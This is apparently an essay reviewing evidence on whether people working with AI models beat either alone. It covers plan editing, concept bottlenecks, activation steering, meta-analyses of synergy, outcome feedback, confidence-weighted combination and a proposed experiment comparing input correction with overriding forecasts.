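Plans got worse on average when people could edit them, mainly because people changed plans that were already good. For example, the agent's original plan for setting alarms was perfect, and the agent completed the task correctly 95% of the time by itself. When people could edit the plan but not the actions, that fell to 75%.

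Plan editing helped in one of the three tasks with flawed plans. This currency task required two transactions, but the agent had put both in one step, so the software carried out only one. In the groups with plan editing, 10% to 13% of people completed the task correctly, compared with nobody in the other groups. In the other two tasks, success with plan editing alone was 8 to 12 points lower than with no human involvement.

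People did better when they could intervene at the stage where the mistake happened. In a travel task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out. Letting people change the agent's actions raised the success rate from about 5% to over 20%.

The group that could change nothing shows how well the agent did alone. But no group did the tasks without the agent, so the experiment can't show augmentation or synergy. People who could edit both the plan and the actions did slightly better than those who could edit neither, but the difference was not significant. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, and people may find it harder to improve on a better agent's plans.

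Other tools have not been tested as directly for accuracy. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype called HIPPO that displays a model's reasoning as a hierarchy of topics, which users can review and change. They report that 16 participants could quickly find and interrupt wrong reasoning and steer the model towards responses that suited them. HIPPO is for decisions with uncertain trade-offs, where people may disagree about what counts as a better answer. *Co-CoT* (2025) describes a simpler design in which, before giving its final answer, the model asks whether the user wants to change any of its steps.

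People can often recognise an important step when they are given a few options. In *GPO* (2025), 50 students chose the most critical of four steps in each of five pieces of reasoning. An algorithm had selected one of the four steps, and the other three were random. Depending on the problem, 44% to 88% of students chose the algorithm's step, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. This doesn't show that they could tell whether the step was wrong or that they could fix it.

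A person can also keep the evidence a model found and reject its conclusion. The baker could check the sales figures the model retrieved against the original document and work out the forecast by hand. But if the model retrieved only documents that supported its conclusion, the baker's own forecast could be wrong in the same direction.

### Concepts and internal features

Some language models do base their answer on concepts that a person can change. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) adds a concept bottleneck to models that classify text. For a restaurant review, the model might mark each of three concepts, food, service and ambiance, as positive, negative or unknown. If a reader changes "service" from positive to negative, the model recomputes only the rating, and the same change always gives the same result.

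Tan and colleagues used ChatGPT to suggest extra concepts and supply missing labels so that they had enough concept labels for training. These labels are cheaper than human ones but less reliable. Models without the bottleneck usually classified text more accurately. The design is also better suited to tasks with a short list of possible answers than to open-ended writing.

The image classifier in *Caption Bottleneck Models* works from written captions and is harder to correct. For most datasets, it averages its scores over five captions of each image. If correcting one caption changes its score for a species by 10 points, the average changes by only 2. The paper's simulated corrections avoided this problem by changing every caption.

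Steering changes the numbers inside a model instead of its text. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At a chosen layer, the software adds a direction $v$ to the model's internal values $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers choose $v$ because it seems to correspond to a feature of the text or the model's behaviour. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The later layers then compute their values from $h'$. A person can read the text they correct, but a change to $h$ is a long list of numbers, so they can judge its effect only by comparing outputs.

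Jia and Mu tested whether steering could change how Gemma-2-9B responded to a mistake in its reasoning. Using the model's internal values, they could predict much better than a simple baseline whether it would silently ignore the mistake, openly correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. But adding the corresponding direction to those values did not reliably change the model's behaviour at any layer or strength they tried, across 11,556 generated continuations. Combining eight directions at the strongest setting changed the behaviour in about 25% of the cases where the model had followed the mistake.

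These experiments tried to change the model's general response to mistakes, not a particular fact, and no users did the steering. They still show that finding a feature inside a model is not enough to control it. The baker would naturally try a written instruction first, because the baker can read it, reword it and delete it. To show that steering is worth the extra trouble, a test would have to compare it with such an instruction on the same cases.

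## Do such teams do better than the person or the model alone?

To find out whether a team does better than either member alone, researchers have to test the person, the model and the team on comparable cases. These experiments use very different tasks and measures, from the accuracy of a diagnosis to the quality of a piece of writing. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, therefore has to put those results on a common scale.

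The usual scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within the two groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the groups' sizes. The factor $J$ corrects for small samples, which make differences look slightly too large. Suppose 20 people working alone get 70% of questions right on average, 20 people with a model get 75%, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference is half a standard deviation, $J$ is 0.98, and g is 0.49. If scores varied half as much, the same five points would give a g of 0.98, so g doesn't measure how much a difference matters in practice.

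The baseline is the person alone for augmentation and the better of the two members for synergy.

### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update, covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

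| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. But in both analyses, teams did worse on average than the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

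The 2024 average combines two groups of experiments with opposite results. Synergy was positive (0.46) where people alone did better than the AI alone, and negative (−0.54) where the AI did better. A team that chose at random between the person's answers and the AI's would score somewhere between the person alone and the AI alone, so people in the first group must have been doing something more useful than choosing at random.

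Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 effects, and its interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48). Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly change synergy.

These averages are poor predictions for any single workplace, because about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The baseline may also be a little too high, because the member that scored better in an experiment was sometimes just luckier. This would make synergy look slightly worse than it is, though I doubt it could explain a value as low as −0.54.

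For the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step in what they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on a different family of models, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the papers. It found no errors in the numbers extracted from the 30 papers it checked.

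The update's synergy result rests on much less evidence than its augmentation result, because only 54 of the 451 experiments, providing 171 effects, also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the synergy estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. The augmentation estimate may be too high, since the reported benefits were larger in smaller experiments.

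The two analyses also cover different technology. The first includes mostly traditional AI, while the second includes only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids. That leaves out the additive models that people can most easily inspect and correct, so we can learn little about them from the second analysis.

In the update, synergy was higher when people and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks (p = 0.031). Augmentation was greater when people were given explanations (p = 0.002), but augmentation compares teams with people alone, so this doesn't show that explanations help a team beat the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

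### Does outcome feedback change the result?

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback.

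| Condition | Number of effects | Synergy (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The last two rows suggest that explanations help only when people can check them against what happened. This is plausible because someone who never learns the right answer can't tell whether a convincing explanation comes with a good prediction, and may just become more willing to follow the AI.

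But no study in the reanalysis randomly gave feedback to only some participants. The comparison is between different studies, and those with feedback may also have had easier tasks or more capable participants. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the factors in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result didn't change. They describe their results as correlational, and several factors together could still explain the difference. The estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on only 24 effects, and the true effect could be below zero.

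Feedback could improve a team without producing synergy. In three studies with data on each case, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals about it. Someone who learns to copy a better AI matches its score, but to beat it they have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

People in many jobs can't get this kind of feedback. A baker knows by Saturday evening how many loaves sold, but the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did not learn how their cases turned out. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

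### Combining judgments by formula

Software can combine a person's answer with a model's after each has judged a case separately. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), using 4,800 distorted images of everyday objects and animals. 145 people classified the images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks also classified them, giving a probability for every possible label. A statistical model learned from cases with known answers how much weight to give each judgment.

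Pairing a person with a network often gave more accurate results than pairing two people or two networks. Beating such pairs is usually harder than beating the person or the model alone, since two people already do better than one.

The reason is that people and networks tend to find different images difficult. The correlation between their underlying confidence was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. For two equally good judges, the strength of their combined evidence under the researchers' model is

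$$r = \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

where $a/\sigma$ is the strength of one judge's evidence and $\rho$ is the correlation. With $\rho$ at 0.4, adding the second judge strengthens the evidence by about 20%. At 0.7 the gain is about 8%, and at 1 the second judge adds nothing.

The person and the model also have to be about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that the mixed pair did best only when the difference in their accuracy fell within a narrow band. Accuracy on the most distorted images fell from 74.8% to 63.6% without confidence ratings or a correction for each judge's typical mistakes.

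Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simpler formula that is itself an additive model. Experts in neuroscience saw two versions of a paper's abstract, one with altered results, and chose the one they thought was real. Three language models did the same. The formula is roughly

log-odds that version A is real = baseline + $w_H$ × (expert's confidence) + $w_M$ × (model's confidence)

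with confidence counted as positive for someone who chose A and negative for someone who chose B. If a confident expert disagrees with a hesitant model, the expert's answer can win even though the model is right more often overall.

Adding a human judgment improved every combination of models, even though the models were more accurate than the experts. When the researchers ignored confidence, teams with a person no longer always beat model-only teams. But in the image task, ignoring confidence did not hurt the teams with a person.

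Yáñez and colleagues avoided the best models because a far better model might leave people nothing to add. They used Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old, and chose test questions on which the gap between models and experts was relatively small. With current models, the benefit could be smaller or disappear.

A team can therefore, in principle, do better than either the person or the model alone, even when the person is the weaker of the two. But in these experiments nobody looked inside a model, corrected an input or saw the model's answer before giving their own. Software combined the answers, and it needed past cases with known answers to learn how to weight them. It could account for a cancelled promotion only if someone's forecast already did.

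### An inventory game

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually good result for people who worked directly with a model's recommendations. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop over many periods. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much incurred storage costs. The score was profit as a share of the most the shop could have earned by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

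A standard formula recommended each order. In some versions, a language model read this recommendation and a description of the product and its recent sales, then suggested its own order.

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person, seeing both recommendations and the language model's reasoning | 0.534 |
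| Language model, with written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

In Baek and colleagues' test for synergy, the team scored 0.5338, about 10% more than the better of the other two arms (0.4842). However, people in the "human-only" arm (the third row) already had the formula's recommendation, so nobody played without an algorithm. People with no help would have had to score above 0.534 to overturn the result. This seems unlikely, since people with some help scored 0.466, but the experiment did not test it.

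An average gain can also arise when no team does better than its better member would alone. Suppose half of the players score 0.40 alone, the other half score 0.56, and the language model scores 0.48. If the weaker players copy the model and the stronger ones ignore it, the teams average 0.52, which is higher than the 0.48 that both the average person and the model score alone.

Baek and colleagues tested for this by comparing each team's score with the person's or the language model's score alone, whichever was higher. The average gain was 0.048 in the first of three games, −0.012 in the second and 0.022 in the third, and only the first was clearly different from zero. They also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the game, did better with the model than either did alone. But these estimates are based on the largest gap between two groups' score distributions, and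 with about 21 people in a group, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 20%. The 60% estimate, from the first game, is therefore convincing, but the estimates of 30% and 36% from the other two are much less so.

One version of the game also included a real input error. Some orders never arrived, but the software still counted them as in transit. For example, a hypothetical shop aims to have 300 units in stock or in transit. It has 40 in stock and 160 listed as in transit, but 100 of those are lost. The formula recommends ordering 300 − 40 − 160 = 100 units, but the shop needs 200.

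A player who notices the lost order can override the recommendation and order 200. But the lost order stays in the records, so every later recommendation will be 100 too low and the player has to keep adding the difference. Deleting the lost order and rerunning the formula would fix the problem with a single correction, but players in the game couldn't do that. Their orders in the later periods of this version were consistently higher than the language model recommended, which Baek and colleagues attribute partly to the model's failure to detect lost orders.

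The last row of the table comes closest to correction with a rerun, because the language model used the person's guidance to calculate new orders. This method scored significantly worse than letting people override orders. But people could override every order and could give guidance only every four periods, so the difference may come from how often they could intervene. They also gave guidance as free text, which the language model might misinterpret, instead of changing a particular input.

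### Evidence from workplaces

In the company forecasts discussed earlier, experienced planners adjusted the computer's forecasts as part of their jobs and often improved them. But the planners chose which forecasts to adjust, and the companies had no record of what they would have predicted without the computer. The data can therefore show whether the team beat the computer, but not whether it also beat the planners working alone, as synergy requires.

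Companies can also plan for overrides. Baek and colleagues cite a warehouse study by Sun and colleagues (2022) that showed the value of designing an algorithm to anticipate how workers would deviate from its packing decisions. This approach treats some deviations as information about the job rather than as mistakes to prevent.

### When can a team beat both members?

A team can gain only if each member knows something that the other's answer doesn't already reflect. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this by asking how well an ideal decision-maker could do with and without the extra information:

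$$\text{added value of } V = R(D, V) - R(D)$$

Here $D$ is one member's decisions, $V$ is the new information, and $R$ is the best average result anyone could achieve using what is in the brackets. For the baker, knowing about a one-off wedding order could add a lot, while knowing about the hotel's regular Saturday order might add nothing.

People often fail to use the information available to them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which more than 5,000 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's own judgments contained about 15%, and only about 30% after they had seen the AI's predictions.

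In one experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate models. One model used two facts that the researchers had made meaningless to participants by relabelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so it could add more to what participants already knew. It reduced their average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model.

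The larger gain from the more informative model depended on a special explanation that highlighted where the model added information people lacked. With this explanation, the error fell by 6.9 points for the more informative model and 5.3 for the other. Without it, judging from the paper's averages, people improved slightly less with the more informative model than with the other. These results all compare against the person alone, so they concern augmentation. The experiment did not include information that only the person has, such as a phone call from a supplier.

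Information sets the limit on what a team can gain, and the way it settles disagreements determines how much of that it gets. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions for yes-or-no decisions. Assume that the team always keeps an answer on which both members agree. Let $p$ be the share of cases where only the person is right and $q$ the share where only the model is. If the team keeps the person's right answer in a fraction $k$ of the first and takes the model's right answer in a fraction $s$ of the second, then

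$$\text{team} - \text{model} = pk - q(1-s), \qquad \text{team} - \text{person} = qs - p(1-k)$$

A team can achieve synergy, meaning it does better than either member alone, only if the member it sides with in a disagreement is right more often than wrong, whether that is the person or the model. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that synergy is generally impossible if the team's decision rule depends only on each member's overall accuracy, so the person needs some clue about the particular case.

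They then examined seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. I calculated the last two columns below from the counts they published.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
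| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal x-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

The team beat both members in the last three studies, which are also the three in which clinicians were more accurate than the AI. The spinal study had the largest gain, but it used only 12 images. (Its published counts add up to 288 decisions, although seven doctors judging 12 images once each would make only 84.)

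In the four studies that showed these failures, clinicians usually kept a right answer when the AI disagreed, but they also kept most of their wrong ones. This suggests that they trusted the AI too little. Giving a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may have made them more reluctant to change it. Campagner and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it.

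Clinicians switched to the AI's right answer equally rarely in the inflammation and colitis studies. They were better at keeping their own right answers in the inflammation study, even though synergy failed there. The main difference between the studies was how often only the clinician or only the AI was right. In the colitis study, only the clinician was right 635 times and only the AI was right 519 times. In the inflammation study, the counts were 397 and 534.

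The same habits can therefore produce synergy when people are stronger than the model but not when they are weaker. If people keep 85% of their own right answers and switch to 35% of the model's right answers, the team beats both the person and the model only when $p/q$ is between about 0.76 and 2.3. This may explain part of the split in the 2024 meta-analysis, even if people who are better at a task are no better at judging when to rely on the AI.

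These formulas leave out cases where the person and the model are both wrong. Choosing between their answers can't fix those cases, but correcting an input might.

### What could people change in these studies?

Almost none of this evidence tests the actions people can take when they can inspect a model, such as correcting it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Some of those people might have been able to correct the system before deciding, but neither meta-analysis reports separate results for systems that people could correct and rerun.

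Dividing a task in advance is the category closest to partial use, because the person and the model each supply a different component. The 2024 analysis contains only three such experiments. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large loss.

The 2026 update almost certainly includes some reruns of another kind, since people using a chatbot can often change the model's input by adding a missing fact and asking again. But the update does not separate people who did this from those who accepted or edited the first answer, so it can't show whether rerunning helped.

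In most of the other studies in this section, people revised a final answer or software combined two finished answers. The written guidance in the inventory game is the main exception. The earlier studies of clinicians with concept sliders and of the planning agent let people correct something before the final answer, but neither tested how well people did alone.

The negative average for synergy is therefore strong evidence that we shouldn't expect much from showing people an answer and letting them change it. But it is weak evidence about letting them correct an input and rerun the model, because hardly any studies have compared that with both the person alone and the model alone.

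### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare four arrangements on the same cases, with errors deliberately added to some of the inputs. Past sales from a real shop would suit this test because the true outcomes are known and an additive model can forecast them reasonably well. The researchers could, for instance, list a promotion that the shop had cancelled, and would give participants documents that reveal the mistake to anyone who checks.

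| Arrangement | What people see | How they reach an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The case and the documents | They enter their own forecast |
| Model alone | Nothing | Software runs the model on the file, including its errors |
| Override only | The case, the documents, the model's inputs, its terms and its forecast | They keep the forecast or type a new one |
| Correction with rerun | The same as in the override group | They can change inputs and rerun the model, and its new forecast is the answer |

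The last two groups have to see the same information. Otherwise, the experiment would mix up the benefit of seeing the model with the benefit of being able to correct it, as many earlier studies do. Researchers should assign people to groups at random and vary which cases contain errors, so that an unusually difficult case doesn't count against one group. They should also run the model with every input correct to find the most that corrections could achieve.

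It is not obvious whether people who correct a model's inputs would do better than people who override its forecasts. Correcting an input removes the whole effect of an error, but a mistaken correction introduces a new error. Someone who overrides a forecast can hedge by moving it only partway toward their own estimate.

Suppose 100 files list a promotion worth 60 loaves, and 20 of those promotions were cancelled. The model's other errors are typically 20 loaves and unrelated to the promotion. People in both groups notice 10 of the 20 cancellations. They also wrongly decide that some of the 80 real promotions were cancelled. The override group takes off 30 loaves each time, while the other group switches the promotion off and reruns the model. The typical (root mean squared) errors, in loaves, would be:

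| Arrangement | 8 false alarms | 2 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Override by 30 loaves | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| Correct and rerun | 32.4 | 28.8 |
| Model with every input correct | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Overriding works better with eight false alarms, because the hesitation limits the damage, while rerunning works better with two. In all four cases, most of the possible improvement is not achieved because people failed to notice half of the errors. The experiment should therefore record whether people noticed each error, whether they changed the right input and whether the final forecast improved. If it recorded only whether the forecast improved, a poor result might look like a failure of rerunning when people had not checked the documents.

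The cases should also include facts that matter but that the model has no input for, such as the wedding order. People who can override the forecast should do better on those cases, because the correction group has nowhere to enter 50 extra loaves. Another group could correct inputs, rerun the model and then adjust the result, which is probably how a sensible company would want people to work. This group would show whether people make a corrected forecast worse by adjusting it.

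The share of cases with errors needs care, since a researcher could make synergy look easy by spoiling so many inputs that the model alone performs terribly. It helps to report clean and faulty cases separately. If $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{faulty}}$ are an arrangement's average losses on each, such as its squared errors, then a workplace where a fraction $e$ of cases contain errors can expect roughly

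$$(1-e)\,L_{\text{clean}} + e\,L_{\text{faulty}}$$

A company could use its own error rate to estimate which arrangement would perform better. The estimate would be only approximate, because people who rarely encounter errors may stop looking for them. The researchers could test this by showing some participants many errors and others very few.

Half of the people in each group could also receive outcome feedback, which would provide the randomised test that Berger and colleagues call for. The experiment would need about 175 people in each of the two groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of g = 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 400 in each to detect a difference of 0.2.
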